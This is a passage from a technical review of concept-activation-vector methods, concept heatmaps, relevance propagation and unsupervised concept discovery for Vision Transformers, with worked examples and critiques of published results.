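Both effects already contain aᵢ, so the gradient does too. T-TCAV then multiplies by attention again, so a patch with twice the attention gets four times the weight, other things being equal. With several heads, the weight is no longer exactly proportional to the square of attention, but attention is still counted twice.

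### Results on four ImageNet classes

Eggen and colleagues tested T-TCAV on every layer of a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They chose four classes (dalmatian, dog sled, fire engine and zebra) and several concepts, including "dotted", "Siberian husky", "red" and "striped". For each concept, they used 120 positive images and drew 120 negative images from the other concepts' image sets. This gives a relative CAV, which separates stripes, for example, from the other concepts rather than from random pictures. They trained 50 CAVs per concept with different negative samples and scored each on 200 images per class.

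In most cases, the concept closest in meaning to the class had the highest score in the deeper layers, as one would hope from a working method, but the scores varied considerably. Eggen and colleagues describe changing only the negative images between the 50 vectors, so the usual t-test against 0.5 doesn't account for the uncertainty from the choice of concept images.

The trend across layers also needs careful interpretation. *Explaining Explainability* points out that concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, meaning that no two vectors in different layers have the same additive effect. A rising curve for "striped" may therefore mean that the model relies more on stripes in later layers, or that the later vector represents something slightly different.

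The concept "Siberian husky" had comparatively low scores for dog sleds. In one photograph at layer 9, the dogs themselves had strongly negative sensitivity. Eggen and colleagues suggest that the vector may lack information needed for the classification or represent something else common in the husky photographs. The scores may also be low because "Siberian husky" is itself an ImageNet class, and a model trained to choose between the two labels may learn to lower its dog sled score when a token looks more like a husky.

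The results for "dotted" are harder to interpret. At layer 6, the spotted areas had positive sensitivity in one dalmatian photograph, but some had negative sensitivity in another. The difference must come from the gradient, which depends on the whole image, because the attention weights never change the sign of a token's sensitivity. The model may respond differently to spots in the two photographs, or the vector may be a poor match for spots on a dog.

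T-TCAV and plain TCAV also gave different scores under the same experimental conditions. Eggen and colleagues don't specify how the tokens entered the plain version, so the attention weights may not be the only cause. They argue that T-TCAV gives a fuller picture of a transformer because it includes attention as well as sensitivity, but they accept that there is no ground truth for judging which score is right. Including more information doesn't make a score more accurate, and the experiment doesn't test whether the attention-weighted change is more relevant.

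### A test with known targets

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, provide a partial substitute for ground truth. They trained 16 classifiers on skin images, each to detect one of four concepts, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. The positive and negative training images differed strongly in the target concept but were closely matched on six others, so TCAV should rank the target first. Four of the classifiers were ViT-B/16, one per concept, and the other twelve were ResNet-50.

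One version of TCAV averages the activations over tokens to fit the concept vector, then sums the gradients over the same tokens. It was applied after blocks 6 and 12 of the ViT, with two kinds of concept set and two sets of test images, for eight settings in total. To pass, the target concept needed an average score that was both the highest and significantly different from that of random vectors in at least six settings.

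TCAV passed for 11 of the 12 ResNets and none of the four ViTs. The ViTs had learned their targets, since each of the 16 classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.909 on its own label (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An alternative test, which used a generative model to change the concepts in the images, identified the target in all four ViTs.

The zero gradients after the last block may explain much of this failure, though Rahman and colleagues don't discuss this. After block 12, only the class token has a gradient. If their average included the class token, that token had a weight of 1/197 when they fitted the vector, but it supplied the whole gradient. If the average left it out, every sensitivity was zero. Four of the eight settings used this layer, so a ViT that failed all four could not pass, however well TCAV worked in block 6. Separate results for block 6 would show whether this is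 the explanation. Without them, the experiment is better evidence against this way of combining tokens than against TCAV on ViTs in general.

Rahman and colleagues also tested the TCAV implementation in Captum, a widely used software library, with its default setting of flattened activations. Across all the networks they tested this way, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. They attribute this to the CNNs, where only pooling and a linear classifier follow the chosen layer, as in Aslam and colleagues' proof. They also found that Captum 0.9.0 reported a CAV accuracy of 0.5 even for two perfectly separable sets. The error did not affect the vectors, but it would mislead anyone who used the reported accuracy to judge them.

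### Classifier normals or differences of means?

All these scores depend on v pointing in the right direction. The original TCAV code trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default to find v, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. The usual alternative is the difference between the average activations of the two image sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference suits TCAV better, because a classifier's weights serve to separate the sets rather than describe how the concept changes the activations.

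A small example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the concept adds 1 to the first. Lighting adds a random amount r, zero on average, to both:

with the concept: (1 + r, r); without it: (r, r)

The difference of means is (1, 0), which is the concept's true effect. A classifier does better with (1, −1), which separates the sets perfectly because subtracting the second dimension cancels the lighting. If the class score has the gradient (1, 2), its sensitivity is +1 along the first vector and −1 along the second. TCAV uses the classifier's vector, so it gives the wrong sign despite the perfect separation.

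Pahde and colleagues call the classifier's vector a filter and the other a pattern. Patterns have another advantage when dimensions differ greatly in scale, as they can in a ViT. If one dimension's values become 1,000 times larger, its entry in the pattern grows by the same factor, whereas its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor. However, a pattern's quality depends on the image sets, and the pattern includes any average difference between their backgrounds. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

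Their main practical test was to remove a shortcut from a trained network. They brightened some of the hand X-rays used to predict a child's age and printed timestamps on some photographs of melanomas, so that networks learned to rely on these cues. They then fitted a concept vector to each cue and fine-tuned the network with a penalty on (∇h · v)², the square of the network's sensitivity to that vector. The table gives the accuracy on test images that all contain the misleading cue.

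| Concept vector | ViT, brightness | ViT, timestamp | VGG16, brightness | VGG16, timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| SVM | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Pattern | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

In VGG16, a CNN, the pattern was clearly best, especially for timestamps. In the ViT, it was almost level with logistic regression, and both beat the SVM. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the skin photographs, the ViT's accuracy was 0.82 with every vector and with no correction. The ViT results are therefore a reason to avoid SVMs, but not to prefer patterns over logistic regression, which T-TCAV uses. They also don't show which method works best on patch tokens, because Pahde and colleagues took their ViT vectors from the last fully connected layer, which gives one vector per image.

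Another of their experiments, which gradually added wrongly labelled images to the concept set for VGG16, may be more relevant to a shared token vector. The SVM's direction deteriorated quickly, while the pattern stayed close to the true direction. Labelling every token in a husky photograph "husky" creates the same kind of error on a large scale. If the mislabelled background tokens resemble those in the negative images, they shorten the difference-of-means vector without changing its direction. T-TCAV with a difference of means would be easy to test.

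### How stable are the scores?

Differences of means also tend to vary less between runs than SVMs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues measured an average standard deviation in the TCAV score of 0.047 with differences of means and 0.134 with SVMs. For RoBERTa, they measured 0.000 and 0.162. An SVM depends on the examples nearest its boundary, which change with each random sample, whereas a mean weights all examples equally.

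But low variance can also mean that the score carries little information. In all five earlier RoBERTa layers tested, the scores from differences of means agreed perfectly with those from the penultimate layer. The penultimate scores can only be 0 or 1, so the earlier ones must have been too. On ImageNet, SVM scores agreed better with the penultimate layer's scores in 9 of the 15 CNN layers tested, and Aslam and colleagues recommend SVMs for such complex datasets.

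Averaging scores over many concept vectors reduces the noise, but *α-TCAV* describes the averaged score as underconfident and as requiring more computation. It describes a single TCAV score as overconfident because each image counts either fully or not at all. It also treats both the concept images and the random images as sources of variation, as did Rahman and colleagues, who drew new sets of both for each of their 20 runs.

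Even so, their TCAV results changed considerably when they retrained a classifier. The rank correlation of concept scores between networks with the same architecture but different random seeds averaged only 0.318. A simple regression of the networks' outputs on measured concepts gave nearly identical profiles, with a correlation of 0.976, which suggests that the networks relied on similar concepts. These averages cover CNNs and ViTs together.

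TCAV also found strong effects in a network trained on shuffled melanoma labels. The network's largest concept effect was 83% of the typical value for the real melanoma classifiers, even though its outputs barely varied between images. This can happen because the score ignores the size of each sensitivity. Reporting the average size of the sensitivities alongside the score would expose such cases, as would running the same analysis on a network trained with shuffled labels.

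## How are concept vectors combined with feature attribution to locate a concept?

A TCAV score describes a whole class and doesn't show where in a photograph the concept matters. Combining a concept vector with feature attribution can produce a heatmap that locates the concept. Depending on the method, the heatmap shows where a layer's features match the concept, which parts of the image caused the match, or where the concept contributed to the class score. Researchers have tested methods for the first two on Vision Transformers, but methods for locating a concept's contribution to a class score come mostly from work on CNNs.

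### Three maps that look alike

Let zᵢ be token i in the chosen layer, xₚ the pixels of patch p, v a concept vector of length 1, and h the part of the network that turns the layer's tokens into a class score. Let m measure how well the whole image matches the concept, for example as the sum of v · zᵢ over all patches.

| Map | Value | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Pᵢ = v · zᵢ | Token i matches the concept |
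| Source | Bₚ = xₚ · ∂m/∂xₚ | Patch p helped to produce the match |
| Contribution | Cᵢ = (v · zᵢ)(v · ∇ᵢh) | The concept content of token i raised the class score |

The source map here uses gradient × input, the simplest attribution rule, but other attribution methods can take its place. The contribution map comes from splitting each token into a part along the concept vector and a remainder, zᵢ = (v · zᵢ)v + rᵢ. Gradient × input then splits in the same way:

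∇ᵢh · zᵢ = (v · zᵢ)(v · ∇ᵢh) + ∇ᵢh · rᵢ

The first term, the concept's share, is its presence multiplied by the sensitivity that TCAV measures. The share is zero if the concept is absent or if the class score doesn't respond to it. T-TCAV's heatmaps omit the presence factor, so they can highlight a patch where the concept is absent but adding it would change the score.

In a photograph of a car, a presence map for "wheel" might highlight only the wheels. The source map could also highlight the bodywork, because the wheel tokens use information from other patches. The contribution map could be blank if the classifier recognises the car by its windscreen.

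### Tracing a match with CDAM

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, introduced a method called CDAM that explains class scores, then adapted it to concepts by changing the target. The concept version has three steps:

1. Run about 30 example images through the model and average their final class tokens to get a concept vector c.
2. For a new image, take the dot product of its final class token with c. This is the match, m.
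3. Score each token Tᵢ that enters the last attention layer, after layer normalisation, with Sᵢ = Tᵢ · ∂m/∂Tᵢ.

The method needs no classifier, so it suits models trained without labels. Brocki and Chung used a DINO model with 8-pixel patches. For the concept "hammer", one map highlighted the hammer but also the wooden handles of nearby screwdrivers. In a photograph of an elephant, part of the trunk counted against "African elephant" and in favour of "zebra". Brocki and Chung suggest that the model mistook the wrinkles for stripes. This is plausible but would need to be tested, for example by smoothing out the wrinkles in the image.

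CDAM stops at the last attention layer, so it scores late tokens rather than input patches. The scores show which patches matter only to the extent that those tokens still represent their own patches. To check the scores, Brocki and Chung removed one patch token at a time before the first block and recorded the change in the class score. These changes correlated with CDAM scores at 0.44, compared with 0.34 for an earlier relevance method. This is modest support for CDAM, and only indirect support for its concept maps, because the targets were classes. Some of the disagreement may come from token mixing between the first and last blocks.

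CDAM's maps also look cleaner than the removal results. On average, 84% of a map's scores were below 5% of its maximum, compared with 66% for the removal test. CDAM gives no score to tokens that receive no attention from the class token. This suppresses noise but could also hide patches whose information reached the class token earlier or through other tokens.

The concept vector has a weakness too, because it averages the example images without subtracting anything. It can be written as c = a + d, where a is the average class token of ordinary images and d is what distinguishes the concept. The match is linear in c, so every heatmap is the sum of a map for a and a map for d. The map for a is the same for every concept. Subtracting the average of a set of random images, as in a difference-of-means vector, would remove it.

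### A target built from the strongest tokens

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, change the target differently because presence scores are noisy. On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of surface materials, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it, even at the best depth. But most images that contained the concept had at least one such token. Goldberg and colleagues call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators and use validation images to choose a threshold for each concept.

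On COCO, detecting a concept from an image's highest token score gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average token and 0.57 for the class token. These results are for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that also accepts images. Detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's token scores passed the threshold.

Goldberg and colleagues explain this pattern with an idealised attention head that looks for a concept and writes the same concept back into the tokens. If two tokens' presence scores differ by Δ, the difference after one layer is

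Δ′ = (1 + λγV) Δ

where γ and λ are the strengths of the looking and writing steps, and V is an attention-weighted variance of the scores. Gaps therefore grow from layer to layer. They grow fastest among the highest scores when the distribution has a long upper tail, until attention concentrates on a few extreme tokens and the relative differences shrink again. Real layers also contain other heads and MLPs, but when Goldberg and colleagues disabled heads of this type, the gap between top tokens and the rest shrank more than when they disabled random heads.

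For localisation, they replace the global concept vector with the average of the SuperActivators in the image itself:

μ(x) = mean of all zᵢ in image x with v · zᵢ ≥ threshold

They then apply nine attribution methods to the average cosine similarity between the image's tokens and the target. Some, such as LIME, SHAP and RISE, hide parts of the input and measure the effect, while others, such as integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, use gradients. The table gives the F1 of the resulting maps against hand-drawn COCO masks, for concept vectors from linear classifiers. The last row uses the presence scores without an attribution method.

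| Method | Llama, global vector | Llama, local target | CLIP, global vector | CLIP, local target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
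| CALM | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MFABA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Presence scores | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The local target never did worse than the global vector with any of the nine attribution methods, though several of the gains are within the margin of error. The plain presence map beat all nine methods in this comparison, and it beat the best attribution map in five of the eight combinations of two models and four image datasets. One exception was Llama on OpenSurfaces, where LIME with the local target scored 0.68 and the presence map scored 0.31.

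A low F1 doesn't mean that an attribution map is wrong. The masks mark only the concept itself, but a correct source map also includes any surroundings that helped produce the match, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of the car and the road. The simpler map is better for outlining an object in COCO.

Insertion and deletion tests are closer to the purpose of a source map. Goldberg and colleagues adapt them to measure changes in similarity to the target instead of changes in class probability. On COCO with Llama, the local target raised the insertion scores of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and MFABA from about 0.40 to 0.44. It also lowered their deletion scores by 0.001 to 0.003, though these were already below 0.01. Goldberg and colleagues report that all nine methods improved on both tests, and that with the local target, insertion scores ranged from 0.430 to 0.443 and deletion scores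 from 0.003 to 0.006.

These gains are hard to interpret because the target is used both to produce the explanation and to test it. If each target is scored by its own similarity, as the description suggests, the comparison is uneven, because an image's tokens are likely to resemble an average of some of those same tokens more than they resemble a vector learned from other images. Scoring both maps by their effect on the same quantity, such as the global presence score, would be fairer.

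The local target also contains everything else the chosen tokens represent, including colour, pose and background. A map for "dog" may therefore explain the similarity to this particular brown dog. This could be why presence scores fell from 0.65 to 0.50 on Llama when the local target replaced the global vector.

### Multiplying presence by class relevance

Neither CDAM with a concept target nor the SuperActivator maps involve a class score. Visual-TCAV, the method by De Santis and colleagues whose clipped presence maps came up earlier, adds one. It works on CNNs and calculates a concept's attribution in four steps:

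1. Average the concept vector over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel. De Santis and colleagues call the result a pooled CAV.
2. Use these weights to make a presence map M, clipped and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate the class relevance R of every channel at every position with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from all-zero activation maps to the real ones. Keep only the positive values.
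4. Weight the relevance by channel, multiply by the presence map and add everything up.

With i for positions and k for channels, the result is

attribution = Σᵢ Mᵢ Σₖ wₖ Rᵢₖ

where wₖ is the pooled weight of channel k, with negative weights set to zero and the largest scaled to 1. Before the final sum over positions, the same product gives a heatmap. For an ox that a network misclassified as a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

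De Santis and colleagues tested the method with a variant of Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. They added coloured letter tags ("C" for cucumber, "T" for taxi and "Z" for zebra) to between 0% and 100% of the training images for small CNNs, then measured each network's accuracy on images with the wrong tags. Visual-TCAV's attributions closely matched the approximate ground truth given by these accuracies. The network trained entirely on tagged images did not use the "Z" tag and classified any image without a "C" or "T" as a zebra, and Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no attribution. For the networks trained on tagged images, TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags because it does not account for the size of each sensitivity.

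De Santis and colleagues leave ViTs to future work because token mixing makes the locations less reliable. They also warn that attributions for different concepts don't add up to the class score. For example, the same evidence can count toward both "car" and "wheel".

*ConEx* uses almost the same product but gets R from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the class score backwards through the network, giving each input of a layer a share proportional to its contribution. The method also finds its own concepts. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model looks for them in the images. To combine the maps for several concepts, *ConEx* weights each one by the relative fall in the class probability when it blanks out the concept's region.

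On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the combined maps scored 59.11 on insertion and 8.49 on deletion, compared with 58.03 and 9.53 for the best of eight other heatmap methods. The weighting step gives *ConEx* some advantage here because it blanks out regions and measures the fall in probability, which is very close to what the deletion test does.

### What ConEx shows for Vision Transformers

For ViTs, *ConEx* gives only global explanations, which describe how concepts relate to a class across many images. It builds concept vectors from layer 6 and evaluates them with two new metrics:

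- Vector-Concept Match (VCM) is the average cosine similarity between a concept vector and the features of image segments that show the concept. The segments come from a held-out set.
- Concept-Class Match (CCM) is the average cosine similarity between a concept vector and the gradient of the associated class score.

Two further tests, similar to insertion and deletion, reveal or hide whole concept segments in order of importance and record the class probability. For ViTs, TCAV scores determine the order. The table compares *ConEx* with the best of three earlier methods that also discover concepts automatically.

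| Metric | ConEx, ViT-Base | Best earlier method, ViT-Base | ConEx, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 35.33 | 33.23 | 51.20 |
| Concept deletion (lower is better) | 10.35 | 11.93 | 8.74 |
| VCM (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| CCM (higher is better) | 18.43 | 12.31 | 28.01 |

*ConEx* beats the earlier methods on ViT-Base, but all its results are worse there than on ResNet-50. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of working with patch-level representations. The difference in CCM may have another cause, since the gradients of two architectures need not align equally well with any set of concept vectors.

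A cosine can't exceed 1, so the CCM values are presumably multiplied by 100, although the paper doesn't explain the scale. ViT-Base's score would then be a cosine of 0.18. This is well above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04. But we would expect that from concepts chosen to distinguish the class, and a vector that represented "hornbill" instead of "yellow beak" could score even higher.

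VCM has a similar gap because it measures only whether a vector matches its own concept. A vector close to the average of all patch tokens could match every concept well and still be useless for telling them apart. Measuring how much better each vector matches its own concept than other concepts would address this. *ConEx* also encodes the test segments in the same way as the segments that define its vectors, which may favour it over methods that encode images differently.

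*ConEx* calls localisation in ViTs an open challenge, citing a survey by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. It quotes the survey as finding that existing methods provide either locations without meaning or concepts without locations, but never both. That sentence doesn't appear in the survey's main text. Lee and colleagues do write that ViTs break the direct link between neurons and image locations on which nearly all concept methods rely. They add that using feature attribution to assign whole-layer concept vectors to image regions has had only "mediocre success", and suggest combining feature attribution with a ViT's division of the image into patches.

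The quoted claim would also be too strong. CDAM and the SuperActivator maps give each concept its own heatmap on transformers, so in principle they can separate a beak from an eye in the adjacent patch. They don't provide the concept's contribution to a class score.

### Why overlap is not enough

Multiplying presence by relevance finds the patches where both are high. Suppose an image has four patches, with these values for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra":

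presence: (3, 2, 0, 0)

class relevance: (0, 1, 3, 0)

product: (0, 2, 0, 0)

The second patch is striped and matters to the zebra score, but its stripes may not be why it matters, since the patch might also show the outline of an ear. Suppose each token has two dimensions, one for stripes and one for ears, and the four tokens are (3, 0), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 0). If the class score has the gradient (0, 1) everywhere, it depends only on ears. Gradient × input then gives exactly the relevance above, so the product highlights the second patch even though stripes have no effect on the score. The contribution map is zero everywhere because it multiplies the stripe values by a gradient of zero.

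Visual-TCAV and *ConEx* would avoid this error, since they weight the relevance by channel before multiplying. Only the stripe channel would count, and it has no relevance. However, this protection depends on different features using different channels. Suppose instead that stripes raise two channels equally, while ears raise the first and lower the second. The second patch, with two units of stripes and one of ears, then becomes

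2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1)

A class score that responds only to ears could have the gradient (½, −½). The two channels then have relevance 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, as before. Both channels have full weight for stripes, so channel weighting removes nothing and assigns all of the ear's relevance to stripes. Keeping only positive relevance would raise the amount assigned to stripes to 1.5.

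This problem is likely to be worse in a ViT, where a few dimensions recover little of a concept vector's segmentation performance. Setting negative weights to zero also makes less sense there, because patch tokens contain many negative values. A dimension with a negative weight and a negative value counts as evidence for the concept in the presence map, but both methods would discard its relevance.

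### Sending relevance through the concept

Conditioning relevance propagation on a concept avoids the overlap problem by following only the relevance that passes through it. For a layer with inputs aⱼ, weights wⱼₖ and outputs yₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ, the basic LRP rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / yₖ) Rₖ

Relevance propagation works backward through the network. An input that supplied 30% of an output gets 30% of its relevance, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, restricts this process to one concept. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of the units that represent the concept, sets the rest to zero and continues back to the pixels. Lee and colleagues' survey lists CRP among promising combinations of concepts and feature attribution.

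If the concept is a vector instead of a set of units, the analyst can split each token into the concept part and the remainder, and keep only the relevance of the concept part. With gradient × input, this share is the contribution Cᵢ defined above. To trace it back to the image, fix each token's sensitivity at its current value, sᵢ = v · ∇ᵢh, and use the following sum as the target for feature attribution:

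q(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ (v · zᵢ(x))

The result shows which patches supplied the concept evidence used in the class score. If a wheel token got its "car" information from the windscreen, the relevance should end up on the windscreen. Tracing relevance back therefore accounts for token mixing as well as overlap, provided the attribution rule handles the earlier blocks correctly.

The split between concept and remainder is still a choice. In the earlier lighting example, the concept added (1, 0) to a token, lighting added the same amount to both dimensions, and the class score had the gradient (1, 2). If lighting adds 0.5, a token that shows the concept is (1.5, 0.5), and the concept's true contribution is 1. Three ways of calculating it give different answers:

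| Vector that measures presence | Vector that measures sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern (1, 0) | Pattern (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Classifier (1, −1)/√2 | Classifier (1, −1)/√2 | −0.5 |
| Classifier (1, −1) | Pattern (1, 0) | 1 |

Using the pattern alone includes the lighting in the concept, and using the classifier vector alone gives the wrong sign. Combining them works because, in Pahde and colleagues' terms, the classifier vector is a filter that measures how much of the concept is present, and the pattern describes what the concept adds to the token. In general, if w is the classifier vector and a is the pattern, scaled so that w · a = 1, the contribution is (w · zᵢ)(a · ∇ᵢh).

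In practice, concept vectors are estimates, and related concepts still share relevance. As with TCAV, the result may also differ from the effect of removing the concept.

### Propagating relevance through attention

LRP's basic rule works for linear layers, but self-attention multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight Aⱼ, and both the vector and the weight depend on the image. The relevance could therefore go to the values, the attention weights or both.

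A rule called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. If attention weight j has relevance Rⱼ, a first-order expansion gives the score eⱼ behind it the relevance

R(eⱼ) = eⱼ (Rⱼ − Aⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

This accounts for competition between tokens, since raising one score lowers the other weights, but it doesn't preserve total relevance. For example, scores of 3 and 0 give attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive a total of only 0.14.

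*HiLRP* (2026) measured this loss in vision transformers. Propagating relevance through the softmax retained 0.29 of the total, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were held fixed. On ViT-Base, the softmax rule located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. *HiLRP* therefore uses fixed weights by default and describes the softmax rule as a contrast-enhancing heuristic.

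Preserving the total is useful if the heatmap is meant to divide up a class score, but it doesn't guarantee that each patch gets the right share. CP-LRP also holds attention weights fixed, so it gives no credit to a concept that matters because it draws the class token's attention to a patch, rather than because of what the patch's value vector contains. For a concept that may work this way, an analyst could compare the two rules and check any disagreement by editing the tokens.

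AttnLRP also assigns no relevance to position embeddings, according to *Revisiting LRP* (2025), which adds a rule to do so. In example images, maps made with this rule covered more of each object, while AttnLRP's concentrated on a few patches. Heatmaps made from position relevance alone looked about as good as AttnLRP's. Position relevance needs care in concept maps because it shows that a location mattered, not that the patch there contained the concept.

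*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies these rules to biological concepts in a DINOv3 model for recognising individual animals. It uses AttnLRP's software with fixed attention weights, which preserved relevance much better on this model than the full set of rules did. For pixel relevance, it uses each image's average colour as the reference point instead of black, the default in gradient × input, because a black reference gives black pixels zero relevance and would hide dark fur or stripes.

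It also explains a concept prediction through individual training images, with a separate backward pass for each one. Many of the resulting heatmaps for a test image were almost identical except for their sign, which depended on the training image's concept label. The training images have similar feature vectors, so each backward pass starts from nearly the same signal and the heatmap mostly shows what the animals have in common. Starting from the difference between images with and without the concept would cancel much of this shared signal, for the same reason that subtracting an average would help CDAM.

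## Can concepts be discovered in patch tokens without labels?

TCAV and Net2Vec can only test for concepts that someone has thought of and collected images for. In concept discovery, an algorithm looks for recurring patterns in a layer's features, and people then examine example images to decide what each pattern represents. Several methods can do this with patch tokens, but it is less certain that the concepts they find in a ViT can be tied to particular parts of an image.

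### Factoring a table of features

A method called ICE, from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, treats every cell of an activation map as one row of a table. With n images, an h × w grid and c channels, the table X has n·h·w rows and c columns. ICE approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

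X ≈ U D

Each row of D is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one cell. ICE finds both matrices with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which minimises the squared error while keeping every entry at zero or above, so concepts can add up but cannot cancel each other out.

Suppose a layer has three channels and two concepts, "wheel" with direction (2, 0, 1) and "road" with direction (0, 1, 1):

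| Cell | Features | Wheel strength | Road strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Arranging a column of strengths back on the grid gives a map of that concept. If the network averages the grid cells and applies a linear classifier, each concept has a fixed importance, which is the dot product of its direction with the class weights. With weights of (1, −½, ½), the importance is 2.5 for wheels and 0 for road. The average wheel strength is 1, so wheels account for the whole class score of 2.5.

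Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. In one experiment with a ResNet-50, people matched a highlighted image region to the correct concept out of five 74.4% of the time with NMF, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with PCA. However, PCA reproduced the network's predictions most accurately and clustering least accurately. NMF was significantly easier to interpret than clustering in only one of three experiments, so its main advantage over clustering is that it loses less information.

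*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but each row of its table represents a random crop of an image. CRAFT enlarges each crop, runs it through the network and averages its activations over all positions, so U holds one set of strengths per crop, not per cell. To locate a concept in a new image, CRAFT finds the non-negative strengths that best fit the image's features, then uses an attribution method to trace that concept's strength back to the pixels. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factors their features from an earlier layer to split the concept into sub-concepts.

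### Negative values and the class token

Both methods assume that features are never negative. This is true of CNN layers that end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but patch tokens contain both positive and negative values. For example, NMF's closest approximation to the token (2, −3) is (2, 0), which loses 69% of the token's squared length.

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues) attributes the negative values to GELU, which transformers typically use instead of ReLU. GELU can't be the main reason, because its output never falls below about −0.17, and the linear layer that follows it can produce values of any size and sign. The keys analysed in the paper also come directly from a linear projection, so replacing GELU with ReLU would not make tokens or keys suitable for NMF.

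As with class activation mapping, ICE's exact calculation doesn't carry over to a ViT that predicts from the class token. A factorisation may therefore describe the patch tokens well without showing whether the prediction depends on them.

### Clusters and subspaces

Clustering can handle negative values. *Visual Concept Connectome* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) applies k-means to features from three CNNs and two transformers, one of them an ordinary ViT. The method first divides each image into segments by clustering its features. For each segment, it blanks out the rest of the image, runs the result through the network again and averages the features. It then clusters these averages, and each cluster is a concept.

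Like CRAFT's crops, the second run prevents a segment's tokens from picking up evidence from the rest of the image. But the network may represent an isolated segment differently from the same region in its usual surroundings.

To check the concepts, the researchers suppressed one at each of four layers. In every model tested, accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. The concepts were coarse in late layers. The average segment grew from 10% of the image in the first tested layer to 54% in the last in the ViT, and from 4% to 48% in ResNet-50. By the final layer, each class typically had about two concepts, one for the object and one for the background.

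The method also measures how an earlier concept affects a later one, using a version of TCAV that replaces the class score with the distance to the later concept's centre. The published formula needs a minus sign, because this distance shrinks when the later features move towards the concept.

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept such as "dog", so Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let each concept span several. Every feature vector then splits into one part per concept and a remainder:

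z = z₁ + … + z_K + z_rest

If the model averages its cells before a linear classifier, the class score splits in the same way, as has been demonstrated on ResNet-50 and Swin. The parts always add up to the score because the remainder counts as one of them, so the sum doesn't show that the concepts are good. In the main experiments, the concepts accounted for only half the squared length of the class's weight vector.

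### A probability model of patches

Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, describe each concept as a Gaussian distribution in the space of patch embeddings. Their method, PACE, assumes that every image arises in three steps:

1. Draw the image's mixture of concepts, θ.
2. For each patch, draw one concept from that mixture.
3. Draw the patch's embedding from that concept's Gaussian.

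PACE then infers the Gaussians for the whole dataset, θ for each image and a set of concept probabilities for each patch from the embeddings that the ViT produced. A Gaussian can be centred anywhere, so negative values in the embeddings are not a problem.

PACE connects the patches to the prediction by weighting them by the attention they receive from the class token in the last layer. A patch with an attention weight of 0.2 in an image of 196 patches counts as about 39 patches. Background outliers that receive a lot of attention could therefore dominate the explanation. PACE also fits the ViT's predicted label and favours similar concepts for an image and a slightly altered copy.

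Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by how accurately a logistic regression can recover the ViT's prediction from θ. But PACE uses that prediction when it estimates θ, which makes the test easier to pass. Even without this overlap, high accuracy would show only that the concepts are associated with the prediction, not that the ViT uses them to make it.

### Concepts that persist through a video

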